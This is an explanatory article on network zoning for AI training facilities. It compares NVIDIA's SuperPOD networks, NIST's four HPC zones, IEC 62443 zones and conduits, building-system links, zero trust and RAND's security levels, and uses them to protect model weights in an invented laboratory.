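# Network zoning in AI facilities: separating training, storage, management and corporate networks

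## The networks of an AI facility and what a zone is

An AI facility is a data center that trains large AI models or runs them for users. Its core is a cluster of hundreds or thousands of servers that work together on one job. Each server has several GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic of training. Separate networks connect the servers to one another, to their storage and to the machines that administer them. The organization that owns the cluster also has an ordinary office network for laptops and email. Network zoning means grouping these systems by the protection they need and controlling the traffic between the groups.

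A trained model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who copies them has the model. Training software regularly saves the weights, usually along with its own working state, in a file called a checkpoint so that the job can resume after a crash. Few outsiders can reach the storage that holds these files, so an attacker may start by emailing an employee, which almost anyone can do. If the attacker gains control of the employee's laptop, zoning largely determines how far they can get from it.

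### One cluster and one laptop

The example here is an invented laboratory with 1,024 servers of eight GPUs each, one checkpoint store, one office network and one researcher's laptop. Its size is realistic. NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, sells clusters as the DGX SuperPOD and publishes a reference architecture (in effect a building plan) for them. *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* (NVIDIA, 2026), issued in April for the Rubin generation of GPUs, describes clusters that buyers assemble from units of 72 servers. Its size table goes up to 16 units, or 1,152 servers with 9,216 GPUs. The laboratory would fill 14 units and put its last 16 servers in a fifteenth.

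NVIDIA intends the system for a single tenant with many users, meaning that one organization owns and operates the hardware and lets its staff submit jobs. Because no other company's jobs run beside the laboratory's, an outsider has to get in through the laboratory's people, its suppliers or a machine it has left exposed.

Suppose the researcher opens an attachment to what looks like a conference invitation, and it installs a program that obeys the attacker. This is phishing, which means using a deceptive message to get someone to run malicious software or give up a password. The laptop is now a foothold, the first system inside the organization that the attacker controls. Going on from there to gain control of other systems is called lateral movement. It doesn't require a software flaw, since the researcher's own password and permissions may give access to the next machine. CISA's *Microsegmentation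 in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, describes the kind of network where lateral movement is easiest: the defenses are at the boundary with the internet, all the data center's servers share one segment, and any compromised device in the organization can potentially reach every one of them.

### What each network carries

The compute fabric connects the GPUs. They train one model together and have to exchange intermediate results at every step, so the fabric must be very fast. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* specifies InfiniBand, a type of network made for supercomputers, with eight ports on each server. The adapters use remote direct memory access, which lets one server read or write another's memory without involving the other server's operating system. Only the GPU servers and the appliances that manage the fabric need to be on it, and people don't need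 access to it. Pieces of the model pass over the fabric continually during training, which makes it attractive to attackers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), published as SP 800-223 by NIST, the US standards institute, warns that direct memory access between servers may bypass the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the protections it provides.

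The storage network carries training data to the servers and checkpoints away from them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* calls for two storage systems. High-performance storage serves many servers reading and writing at once, and NVIDIA tells customers to keep datasets and checkpoints there in its administrators' guide for slightly older SuperPODs. The storage network is a more attractive target for a thief than the compute fabric, because a checkpoint contains the whole model in finished files and most file systems of this kind rely on each attached server to enforce its users' permissions. User storage holds home directories and logs. According to NVIDIA, customers often provide it by sharing another folder from a file server they already have. If office computers use other folders on that server, the server is a bridge, meaning a system that works on both sides of a boundary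 and can let an attacker cross it.

In-band management means administering a server through its running operating system and its ordinary network port. In NVIDIA's design, the in-band management network also carries other traffic. Administrators use it to install software on the servers, jobs use it to fetch code and data from outside the cluster, and researchers use it to log in and submit work. Nearly everyone needs it, so it is not a restricted network, despite its name. An attacker would value it both for getting in from the office and for sending stolen files out.

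The out-of-band management network reaches each server through its BMC, a small separate computer on the server's board that works even when the operating system is down. The BMC can switch the server off, reinstall it or monitor what it does. NVIDIA connects the management ports of servers, switches, storage appliances and power equipment to this network, and sees no case in which an ordinary user needs direct access to them. An attacker who reached this network could take over machines from below the operating system, and security software running in the operating system could do little about it.

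The orchestration control plane is a set of servers, not a network, and it decides what code runs on which machines. Researchers submit jobs to a scheduler such as Slurm, which is common on supercomputers, or to Kubernetes, which manages software packaged in containers. NVIDIA also makes a scheduler for Kubernetes, Run:ai. NVIDIA's Base Command Manager installs and configures the cluster's machines. An attacker who controlled these servers would not need to break into GPU servers one at a time. The table combines the connections that NVIDIA's *Management Servers* lists with those of the GPU servers. "BMC only" means that the machine's BMC is on the out-of-band network but its operating system is not.

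| Machines | Compute fabric | Storage network | In-band network | Out-of-band network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | yes | yes | yes | BMC only |
| Slurm login servers (2) | no | yes | yes | BMC only |
| Run:ai servers (3) | no | yes | yes | BMC only |
| Administrators' Kubernetes servers (3) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Base Command Manager servers (2) | no | no | yes | yes |

The division is sensible but limited. Machines that ordinary users log in to can reach storage but not other machines' BMCs, while administrators' machines can reach those BMCs but not storage. But all the machines in the table are connected to the in-band network. Base Command Manager also supplies the GPU servers' operating systems, so anyone who controls it can access the checkpoints without a direct connection to the storage network.

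The corporate network connects laptops, email, chat and office applications. Everyone in the laboratory needs it, including people who have never submitted a job, and it is where passwords and login sessions are easiest to steal. It is outside the SuperPOD but connects to it. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, in the edition for the previous generation of servers, recommends at least two links of 100 gigabits per second for the uplink and for access to the customer's corporate network. NVIDIA's installation instructions for the GB200 rack, another recent model, describe a more direct arrangement. The head node, the server that runs Base Command Manager, has one connection to the enterprise network and another to the out-of-band ports of all the equipment in the rack, so it is the only machine between the corporate network and every BMC.

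### What makes a zone

A zone is a group of systems under one security policy, with every connection in or out controlled. The American industrial security standard ANSI/ISA-99 defines it slightly more loosely, as a grouping of assets "that share common security requirements". IADC's *Security Zone* reproduces this definition in a lexicon for the drilling industry, with notes adding that a zone has a clear border and that mechanisms at the edge and inside enforce the policy. The approved paths across that border are called conduits, which ISA (2020), the automation society behind the standard, defines as groups of communication channels with common security requirements.

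Network engineers have several other ways of dividing systems up, and it is easy to take one of them for zoning.

A subnet is a range of network addresses whose members can reach each other without going through a router. A machine's subnet indicates where it is on the network but not what it may do. A VLAN, or virtual local network, uses labels on traffic to make one switch behave like several, so machines in different VLANs need a router to communicate. A physical network consists of particular cables and switches. Any of these can help enforce a zone's border, but none of them is a policy.

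A trust domain is a set of systems that rely on the same authority to establish who someone is or what that person may do. It can span several zones. Guo and colleagues note that in a supercomputer, depending on configuration, "root" (the account with full privileges) on one compute server may be equivalent to root on every system in the cluster. A firewall between two groups of machines does little to stop an attacker using an account that both groups accept, if the firewall permits the kind of connection that account normally makes.

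Guidance differs on whether separate zones need separate cables. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Network Security Zoning* treats zoning as a logical design that does not constrain the physical one. Guo and colleagues highly recommend several physical networks, for access control and because administrators can use one to diagnose a fault in another. NVIDIA keeps the compute fabric physically separate but runs storage and in-band traffic over one physical Ethernet, where VXLAN keeps them apart by wrapping one network's traffic inside another's.

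The out-of-band network is harder to classify. NVIDIA describes it as "physically and logically isolated", and it has its own switches in the racks. But the same document lists it among the networks that run as VXLAN overlays on a common physical network. In the design it describes, the cluster's routers also announce out-of-band addresses to the customer's network, so the customer's routers learn how to reach them, though a firewall on the customer's side can still block the traffic. The out-of-band network still fits the definition of a zone, but its border depends on the configuration of shared switches and of that firewall. Separate cabling with no route to the office would leave fewer settings to get wrong.

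Two awkward cases show what the definition commits one to.

Suppose the laboratory puts its office laptops in one VLAN and its Slurm login servers in another, and the router between them forwards everything. A laptop cannot overhear broadcasts among the servers, and certain tricks for impersonating a neighboring machine work only within a single VLAN. But the laptop can still connect to any port on any login server, which is all an attacker with a stolen password needs. By the definition, this is at most one zone. It would become two if the laboratory gave the router a list of permitted sources, destinations and ports and had it drop everything else. The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the security rules for payment-card data, takes a similar view. Its examples of segmentation include firewalls, routers with strong access control lists, and VLANs, provided they restrict access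 to a particular part of the network. It gives no general method for achieving adequate segmentation because that depends on each organization's controls.

A subnet that looks flat can contain several zones. For example, all the login servers and some office machines might share a subnet with no router or firewall between them, while each machine runs its own firewall and refuses all traffic that nobody has approved. Each machine, or each group of machines with the same rules, is then a separate zone. CISA counts firewalls on individual hosts among the accepted means of segmentation and notes that they can keep working wherever the machine is.

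Because each of these firewalls runs on the machine it protects, an attacker who gains administrator rights on a machine can switch its firewall off. The firewalls on neighboring machines still block the attacker's traffic, but nothing on the compromised machine now stops it from sending files to the internet. To prevent that, the laboratory would still need a control between the machine and the internet.

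This approach has a further problem on a GPU server. Traffic that reaches the BMC through a separate port does not pass through the operating system's firewall, and direct memory access over the compute fabric may also bypass it. NVIDIA's design partly addresses this for Ethernet. Storage and in-band traffic pass through a BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor, which NVIDIA describes as the "host-based network segmentation endpoint" for that traffic. An attacker who takes over the server's operating system does not automatically control the card, provided that the laboratory has not let the server administer it. The InfiniBand ports use different adapters and do not have this protection.

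A zone is a group of systems, so connecting a GPU server to four networks does not put it in four zones. The server's operating system belongs to the zone whose policy governs it. The BMC on the same board is a separate computer with a separate policy, so it should belong to another zone.

### NIST's four zones

SP 800-223 (Guo et al.) provides the closest thing to a standard map of such a cluster. It covers high-performance computing in general, the field of supercomputers, and mentions AI training as one use. Its model divides a system into four zones by function.

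The access zone contains the servers through which users and administrators enter, such as login servers, web portals and data-transfer machines. Only this zone connects directly to external networks. The management zone runs the schedulers, configuration databases, logs and tools for controlling hardware. The computing zone contains the compute servers and the fast network that joins them, and the data storage zone holds the large shared file systems. Guo (2024) explains in the slides *NIST High-Performance Computing Security Working Group* that the zones provide different services and face different threats, so different security guidance may apply to each. For example, malware scanning is routine on an office server but may be too slow to be practical on file systems of this size.

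In the laboratory, an administrator would log in to the access zone and pass a further check before reaching the management zone. The researcher would log in only to a login server and submit jobs from there with the scheduler's commands, without logging in to the machine that runs the scheduler.

Most of NVIDIA's machines fit this map. The Run:ai servers fit less well because they schedule jobs, which is management work, but also serve ordinary users, which belongs to access. The larger disagreement is over routing. Guo and colleagues keep the management zone on networks with no route beyond the cluster's perimeter, whereas NVIDIA announces routes for both its management networks to the customer. A laboratory that follows NIST on this point has to change NVIDIA's default.

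A companion document, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (SP 800-234; Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to these systems. It starts from the catalogue's "moderate" baseline and tailors 60 controls. It lists AI training as one use of these systems and protecting AI models as one reason to secure them.

The four-zone model has no place for building equipment. SP 800-223 mentions power, cooling and water only in a list of other threats, as possible targets, but in a modern cluster this equipment also has network connections. Each rack in the Rubin design draws about 225 kilowatts and depends on liquid cooling, and its power shelves are on the out-of-band network. NVIDIA also expects the customer to provide a building management system, the computers that control equipment such as power and cooling, and to integrate it with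 the cluster. An attacker in that system could at least stop a training run. Depending on how the laboratory connects the system, the attacker might also be able to reach the networks that control the servers, and the NIST model does not specify which zone's rules should apply to that connection.

The bigger omission is the corporate network, which appears only alongside the internet as an example of an external network. This is reasonable for a national supercomputing center, whose users are scientists from many institutions with laptops the center doesn't control. In the AI laboratory, the same company issues the laptops, runs the email system and employs the administrators, who also read their own email on the office network. Treating that whole network as hostile is a sound rule for traffic entering the cluster, but it doesn't help set policy inside the office network.

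NVIDIA also leaves the matter to the customer. In its administrators' guide, it places one gateway for users and another for administrators in front of the cluster, assigns both to the corporate IT environment, and adds that they might be the same machine. If the laboratory used one machine for both, the researcher's laptop would connect every day to the machine from which administrators reach all 1,024 servers.

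## Drawing zones and conduits from a risk assessment

NVIDIA's design and NIST's map both stop at the office network, so the laboratory has to draw its own zones to cover everything between a laptop and a checkpoint. The best-established method comes from ISA/IEC 62443, a family of standards for securing industrial control systems, the computers that run physical equipment in places such as factories and power plants. ISA develops the standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Part 3-2, IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), explains how to turn a risk assessment into a drawing of zones and conduits.

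### From risks to zones

The organization first decides which systems to assess and lists every way into them. It works out the worst an attack could do, then groups the systems into zones by risk and function. If the risk is more than it will tolerate, it assesses each zone and conduit in detail, looking at threats, weaknesses, consequences and existing defenses. It adds defenses until it can accept the remaining risk, then documents the result and has the systems' owner approve it.

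Part 3-2 suggests an initial split that separates business systems from control systems. It also lists separate categories for safety equipment, temporarily connected devices, wireless devices and devices that connect through outside networks. A researcher's laptop on home Wi-Fi fits the last three categories. In *How to Define Zones and Conduits*, a post for ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), Maximillian Kon warns that many people stop after this initial split, thinking they have finished. The detailed assessment usually changes the drawing and adds a long list of defenses.

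It also gives each zone and conduit a target security level from 1 to 4, defined by the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources. A white paper from ISAGCA describes the higher levels. Level 3 is for sophisticated attackers with moderate resources. Level 4 is for those with extended resources, high motivation and skills specific to control systems. (RAND, a US research organization, grades AI laboratories from SL1 to SL5, which is a different scale.)

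The target level is useful only when compared with the achieved level, which describes what the zone would withstand as it actually runs. PLCnext's *Security levels*, a guide for users of one industrial control platform, adds the capability level, which describes what a component could support. A firewall capable of level 3 achieves almost nothing if someone has set it to allow all traffic. A single number per zone can also hide differences in what the zone needs. The standard groups its technical requirements under seven headings, including data confidentiality and resource availability, and an organization can set a different level for each. A cooling system, for example, needs a high level for availability but can have a lower one for confidentiality, because few people would want to steal its temperature readings.

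### Conduits, cables, firewall rules and bridges

A conduit groups channels, which IEC defines as specific logical or physical links between assets. The laboratory also needs each conduit to have named endpoints, a protocol and a direction, so that staff can check whether a given connection belongs to it.

A single cable can be a conduit, and Kon's examples include a serial cable between two computers. But the laboratory's Ethernet cables carry both storage and in-band traffic, so one cable can hold parts of several conduits. Two redundant cables can also serve the same conduit.

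A firewall rule enforces part of a conduit, usually by allowing certain addresses and ports. Such a rule can allow much more than the laboratory meant to approve. For example, NVIDIA's DSX Exchange passes messages between building equipment and cluster software. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the gateway in front of it does not filter messages by topic, and permissions inside the messaging system control which ones may cross. A firewall rule that opened the port would let through both a temperature reading and a request to cut a rack's power.

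A bridge between zones can exist without anyone approving it. If a technician uses the same password for email and for the cooling controls, an attacker who steals it can cross between zones by a route that isn't on any drawing. An approved endpoint can also become a bridge. For example, the login server is supposed to accept connections from laptops, and an attacker who takes it over gains a foothold on the cluster's side of the border.

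The standard covers conduits less fully than zones. *Security Aspects of Zones and Conduits in IEC 62443* (2026), by a Norwegian group from research and industry, argues that conduits need more detailed treatment. It offers principles for building them and a flow chart for connecting zones with different security levels. The laboratory has to make such a connection at the edge of the office network, which an attacker can enter with one email.

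### The older Purdue layers

Before 62443, industrial engineers mostly arranged networks by the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's computers by their distance from the physical process. In the version that Cisco (2022) reproduces, level 0 holds the devices that sense and act on the process. Above them come control and supervision, then the operation of the whole site, and finally the company's business systems at level 4. The Purdue model gives every plant much the same layers. In 62443, as Cisco notes, the segmentation is based on the risk assessment, so two plants with the same equipment could have different zones. The models can be combined. *Zones and conduits, protecting our industrial network*, from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, calls for at least one zone per level.

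The Purdue model is a poor guide to zoning the cluster itself. It groups systems by their distance from a physical process, which is of little use in deciding how to protect the cluster's most valuable asset, a file. The model would probably put the login servers, the scheduler and the checkpoint store on the same level, even though losing a checkpoint is far worse than losing a login server. According to another ISAGCA post, separating office from industrial networks is a good start, but the industrial side needs further zones inside it.

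The layers fit much better in the plant that cools the cluster.

### Cooling, power and building management

The building zone contains pumps, coolant valves, leak sensors, circuit breakers, power meters and the building management system that controls them. This equipment is called operational technology, or OT. An AI laboratory can easily forget it because facilities staff and contractors usually look after it and it holds no model weights. But ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems* notes that the networks monitoring this equipment often extend to corporate IT, mobile devices and outside cloud services. In an AI facility, these networks also connect to the software that runs the cluster.

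NVIDIA documents this link for its GB200 and GB300 racks in the instructions for Mission Control, a software suite that includes Base Command Manager. BMCs detect leaks inside the trays that hold the processors and switches, while the building system monitors the pipes in the racks and the hall. The two systems communicate over MQTT, a protocol in which programs publish messages to a server, called a broker, and subscribe to the messages they need.

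If Base Command Manager detects a leak in a rack, it immediately cuts the output of the rack's power shelf and notifies the building system. The building system then opens the rack's circuit breakers and closes its coolant valves in both directions. If the leak affects a whole row, the building system cuts power to every rack in the row, shuts down the cooling unit and informs Base Command Manager.

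According to NVIDIA's *BMS Integration Companion Guide*, DSX Exchange lets cluster software request that the building system cut off a rack's coolant or electricity, and lets an AI agent request a different coolant temperature. When the building system reports a leak, the cluster software can take servers out of service and move their work within seconds.

NVIDIA describes these as functions and reports no attacks on them, but an attacker who controlled the building system could switch off racks directly. They could also send false leak reports, causing the cluster software to remove the servers from a training job, or hide a real leak until it ruined the hardware.

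Stealing a model this way would be harder. The documented messages carry readings and requests, and none lets the sender run a command on the cluster. But in NVIDIA's sample configuration, the program that receives these messages runs on all the head nodes, alongside Base Command Manager. A flaw in that program, or a password shared between the cooling system and the cluster, could let an attacker in the cooling system take control of every GPU server.

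An attacker who already controlled Base Command Manager could use the link in the other direction, reporting false leaks so that the building system cut power and coolant. NVIDIA gives the building system the final say over requests in DSX Exchange and recommends that it check them against safe limits. This works well for a coolant temperature, but a request to isolate a rack has no range to check, and the building system can't confirm the leak independently because it can't detect leaks inside a tray. The laboratory could limit how many racks such requests can shut off before a person has to approve more, but in a real flood the remaining racks would stay on until that person approved.

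Which side opens the connection also matters. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, published in 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre with CISA and other agencies, recommends that every connection start from inside the OT network, so that the network has no port open to outsiders. Mission Control does not follow this recommendation, because its broker is part of the building system and the head nodes connect to it. In DSX Exchange, the building system connects outward to a broker on the IT side. A laboratory using Mission Control can get a similar result by putting the broker in its own small zone, where both sides connect to it and neither accepts a connection from the other. NVIDIA recommends encrypting this traffic and protecting the broker with a firewall. Its sample configuration uses port 1883, which MQTT conventionally uses for unencrypted traffic,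 so anyone who copies it should check that encryption is on.

NCSC also wants a tested plan for cutting OT off in an emergency. If the laboratory disconnected the building system from the broker, BMCs would still start a shutdown timer on leaking compute trays, and the building's own sensors could still trigger its valves. But if Base Command Manager detected a rack-level leak, it could cut only the power, so the plan should name someone to close the coolant valves by hand.

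### Nine zones for the laboratory

The exercise should cover the corporate network as well as the cluster, because the company controls both and the attacker starts in the office. The internet is an external network and stays outside the exercise's scope. If the laboratory expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its main model, it might arrive at the following zones and targets, assuming its cooling works like the systems NVIDIA documents.

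| Zone | Contents | Worst result of a compromise | Target level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Laptops, email, chat | Attacker acts as an employee | 2 |
| Access | Login servers | Attacker submits jobs as any researcher | 3 |
| Administration | Workstations used only to run the cluster | Attacker acts as an administrator | 4 |
| Management | Base Command Manager, schedulers | Control of every GPU server | 4 |
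| Out-of-band | BMCs and their switches | Control from below the operating system | 4 |
| Compute | GPU servers, compute fabric | Theft of the model while it trains | 4 |
| Storage | Checkpoints, datasets, home directories | Theft of the finished model | 4 |
| Broker | MQTT server | False leak reports and requests | 3 |
| Building | Cooling, breakers, leak sensors | Racks lose power or coolant | 3 |

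In NIST's map, researchers and administrators enter through the same access zone. The risk assessment separates them because a stolen administrator session can do much more damage than a stolen researcher session. The low target for the corporate zone is debatable, since email and chat contain secrets too. It reflects a judgment that a laboratory with hundreds of laptops in daily use will eventually lose control of one, and should spend more on protecting the zones behind the corporate one.

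Several zones would fall short of their target levels at first. NVIDIA's default of announcing out-of-band addresses to the customer's routers is hard to reconcile with level 4, and a firewall can't fix the storage zone's reliance on each attached server to enforce permissions. These gaps become the laboratory's list of work.

The table below shows the conduits, with the zone that opens each connection on the left and the zone that accepts it at the top. A double arrow means data moves both ways, and a left arrow means data comes back to the zone that opened the connection. An empty cell means the connection is denied, and a dash marks traffic within one zone. The out-of-band, storage and broker zones have no rows because they may not open connections to other zones. The corporate, administration and building zones have no columns because they may not accept connections from other zones.

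| Opens the connection | Access | Management | Out-of-band | Compute | Storage | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | SSH ⇄ log in, submit jobs | | | | | |
| Access | – | Slurm ⇄ pass jobs to the scheduler | | | NFS ⇄ use home directories | |
| Administration | | SSH ⇄ administer the cluster | | | | |
| Management | | – | HTTPS ⇄ control power, read leak sensors | Slurm ⇄ start and stop jobs | | MQTT over TLS ⇄ leak alerts, isolation requests |
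| Compute | | HTTPS ← fetch system software at startup | | – | NFS ⇄ read data, save checkpoints | |
| Building | | | | | | MQTT over TLS ⇄ send readings, receive requests |

SSH is the usual protocol for encrypted logins, NFS is a protocol for sharing files, and TLS encrypts the traffic. The table is simplified, and a working laboratory would also need entries for name lookup, clock time, logging, and bringing in datasets and software.

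The table permits ten of the 72 possible sender-receiver pairs among the nine zones. The attacker on the researcher's laptop can open a connection to only one zone. But from there they can log in, as the researcher does every day, and submit a job that runs on a GPU server and reads a checkpoint from storage. These permitted steps form a transitive path, which is a route between two systems that have no permitted direct connection.

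With only the flows in the table allowed, the attacker still can't connect to a BMC or a coolant valve, and has to work through the scheduler with the researcher's permissions. Whether they get the model now depends on which files the researcher's jobs can read, which a table of network flows doesn't determine. They could also look for a flaw in the service that supplies system software, since a GPU server is allowed to connect to it. Breaking into that service could give them access to the management zone, which has paths to the BMCs and the broker.

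### Training does not fit the split between development and production

Many companies also separate their systems by stage. Developers write and test software in one zone, often with invented data, and only approved versions move to the production zone, where the real data is. According to Data Center Knowledge, companies usually do this to stop people from experimenting on live systems, keep sensitive data on fewer machines and make it harder for an attacker to move from a weakly protected development server to a production one. ISO 27001, a widely used security standard, requires the separation.

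Training a model is development work, but it needs production data. Invented data won't produce a useful model, and some faults appear only when thousands of GPUs run together. Researchers' unfinished code therefore has to run on the laboratory's best hardware, close to its most valuable files.

Data Center Knowledge proposes an isolated AI zone within production, where data scientists can experiment on real data. Changes to the AI platform itself still go through the ordinary stages. The laboratory could stage these changes fairly easily. For example, it could test a new version of Slurm on its last 16 servers, with no checkpoints attached, before installing it on the other 1,008.

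The AI zone is harder, because experiments and the main training run would still share it. Kon's rules allow zones to have sub-zones, so the laboratory could divide this one by what an attacker would gain. Experiments on small models would run in one sub-zone, with access to training data but not to the main model's checkpoints. The main run would have its own sub-zone, which would accept only code reviewed by a second person. An attacker using the researcher's laptop could then submit an experiment but not read the main model.

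This stops working when an experiment starts from the main model, as fine-tuning and many safety tests do. The servers running it need a full copy of the weights, so they need the same target level as the main run. If most researchers do this work, most of them need access to the high-security sub-zone, and the division protects much less.

### Objections from practice

A risk assessment suits a refinery that stays the same for years better than a cluster whose servers change projects every week. Attaching the policy to a role instead of a machine partly solves this. Operators can then move a server by erasing it and applying its new zone's configuration, without a new assessment. NCSC suggests agreeing on risk limits before building a connection, so that later changes can be measured against them. This works less well for new kinds of connection. For example, an assessment that assumed people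 set the coolant temperature has to be reopened when an AI agent starts doing it. In guidance on connected industrial devices, IEC (2025) notes that the drafting committee is also revising parts of the standard to account for emerging technologies.

Exceptions are a more serious problem, because one new entry can open several paths. Suppose a facilities manager wants to see coolant temperatures on an office laptop, and the laboratory lets the corporate zone connect to the building system. An attacker on any office laptop can then try to reach the head nodes through the building system and the broker, without touching a login server. NCSC's alternative is to copy the readings in one direction to a server in a buffer zone and let office computers query the copy. It also asks for a written business case for each connection, covering its purpose, the effects of a compromise and the senior person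 who owns the risk. This slows the approval of new exceptions, partly by design, but doesn't remove old ones unless someone reviews them.

Data Center Knowledge points out that monitoring and software deployment tools have to work across zones, so some exceptions are unavoidable. It recommends opening the firewalls only for the particular tool, but an attacker who takes over that tool can still use all of those openings.

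The last objection is that a zone can have strong controls at its border but none inside. The laboratory's compute zone contains 1,024 servers, and an attacker on one of them might be able to reach all the others. NCSC's answer is micro-segmentation, which restricts traffic between individual devices or services within a zone. Its example is a sensor that may communicate only with its own controller. Micro-segmentation suits the building zone, where the same devices exchange the same kinds of messages every day. In the compute zone, servers working on a large training job must read and write one another's memory at full speed. The laboratory can separate one job from another, but it has to leave traffic unrestricted between the servers working on the main model.

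## Isolated enclaves and zero trust compared

Micro-segmentation is worthwhile only if an attacker may already control a machine inside the zone. Zero trust is an access model that extends this assumption to the whole organization. It checks the user, the device and the request each time, and does not grant access based on network location alone. An enclave is a zone with only a few guarded connections to outside networks, or none, and its designers concentrate on what crosses its boundary.

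In a simple enclave, the checkpoint store accepts requests from a GPU server because both are inside the same boundary. Under zero trust, it could accept a request from a laptop in a hotel if the user and device are approved and the policy allows the request. An attacker who controls a researcher's laptop can't connect to a fully closed enclave, so someone or something has to bring the attack inside. Under zero trust, the attacker can always send a request, and gains access only if it passes the checks.

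The US National Security Agency's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) describes zero trust as an addition to perimeter defenses, so adopting it doesn't make zones unnecessary. The network part of the same guidelines, which begins with *Capability 5.1*, has organizations map their traffic, divide the data center into large segments such as compute and storage, and then divide those further. Traffic stays blocked unless a rule permits it. One sample rule gives a user full rights to a resource on site and limited rights when working remotely. Under zero trust, a user's location can therefore be a reason to restrict access, but it can't be enough to grant it.

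A virtual private network (VPN) is an encrypted connection that gives a remote laptop an address on the internal network, as if it were plugged in there. Requiring a VPN to reach a cluster does not isolate the cluster if the network behind the VPN is flat, meaning that any machine on it can connect to any other. The VPN keeps out only people without an account, so an attacker who controls a researcher's laptop and account can try every server. A VPN could serve as a guarded entrance to an enclave if it let laptops connect only to a single login server.

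### From Operation Aurora to the NSA's guidelines

In January 2010, Google announced that an attack originating in China had penetrated its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. The campaign, which also hit other large companies, became known as Operation Aurora. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that the attackers used targeted phishing, which is much how the attacker in the invented laboratory begins.

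Google responded with BeyondCorp, a project that rebuilt how its staff reached internal systems. Rory Ward and Betsy Beyer described it in 2014, in the first of a series of papers from the company. Employees no longer got any privilege from being in a Google building and went through the same checks there as in a coffee shop. Google kept an inventory of its devices and gave each one a certificate to identify it. Internal applications sat behind an access proxy, a server open to the internet that checked the user, the device and the application's rules before passing a request on. Staff no longer needed a VPN for those applications.

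Checking each device against an inventory stops an attacker who steals a password and tries it from an unlisted computer. It gives less protection against an attacker who runs programs on a researcher's laptop, because the device and the user's session are both genuine.

NIST turned zero trust into a general architecture in August 2020 with SP 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. It separates access decisions from their enforcement. A policy engine decides whether to grant access, using the user's identity, the state of the device and other signals. A policy administrator then sends a command to an enforcement point, such as an access proxy, to open or close the connection. NIST lists micro-segmentation as one way to build this architecture. It also warns that an attacker who subverts the policy engine could get forbidden requests approved. The attacker could therefore gain access to every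 zone whose requests the engine decides.

The NSA's guidelines break the architecture into tasks for the US Department of War (the Department of Defense), its contractors and other operators of national security systems. The department's strategy contains 152 activities, and the guidelines cover the 91 that make up its "Target" level. Fourteen of these are discovery work, such as listing users, devices and applications. NSA (2026) released the two later phases, with 36 and 41 activities, on January 30. In May, NSA (2026) opened a website for the guidelines and said it would add future phases, though according to the primer, guidance for the remaining 61 activities only "may be developed".

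One activity separates control, management and data traffic. The laboratory would find this laborious, because NVIDIA's in-band network mixes administrators' work with other traffic.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's security levels require both models. The table lists the attacker each level should stop, the zero trust stage it requires, and its main network requirements. The stages come from CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, which starts at "Traditional", so SL1 requires very little.

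| Level | Attacker | Zero trust stage | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Traditional | Firewall that inspects application traffic |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Initial | Separate guest network; staff work with weights only from the internal network or a VPN |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | Advanced | Devices authenticate to join the network; weights on dedicated machines, behind restricted interfaces or on an isolated network |
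| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Optimal | Weight storage physically separate from other systems, with specialized hardware at every connection |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Optimal | Weights on a completely isolated network, except copies in special tamper-resistant devices |

A laboratory can reach SL3 without an isolated network if its interfaces to the weights are restrictive enough. At SL4 and above, it needs both physical separation and the most mature form of zero trust.

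The requirements for SL4 and SL5 are less certain than those for the lower levels. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Estimates of laboratories' current security levels are rough. In 2024 RAND wrote that many organizations already had many of the protections, especially at the lower levels, and that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not assign levels to individual laboratories. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security engineers from AI companies, wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. This goal implies that the task force doesn't think they can do it yet.

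### The SL5 draft

The strictest published enclave design is in this task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from March 2026 by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues. They plan for an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research and gets more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. Such a laboratory would lose less by disconnecting from the internet.

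The design has two layers. The outer layer, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network. It is used for research, development and internal use of models, and can include several data centers and remote offices. Every site must follow the relevant parts of the US government's standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryptors in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. Two suppliers could still use the same faulty chip or software library, so the laboratory would have to check each product's components.

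Weight Enclaves, the inner layer, contain every system with direct access to the protected models, including the systems for training, fine-tuning and studying a model's internal workings. Each enclave stays in one building and has no direct network link to another enclave. Its machines run only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. Nobody may write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A hardware cap on outbound bandwidth is meant to make copying the weights out impractically slow.

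Thiergart and colleagues call these enclaves "air-gapped subnetworks", but the enclaves connect to the outer layer through controlled interfaces for delivering code and querying models. An air gap normally means no network connection, so the term fits the outer boundary better.

The design borrows from zero trust inside a Weight Enclave. AI chips must prove their identity to one another before exchanging data, without relying on the servers that host them. They must also encrypt the links between them and be able to block their own host from reading their memory. Current hardware doesn't fully support this. According to the draft, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on protections in the server's main processor, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks.

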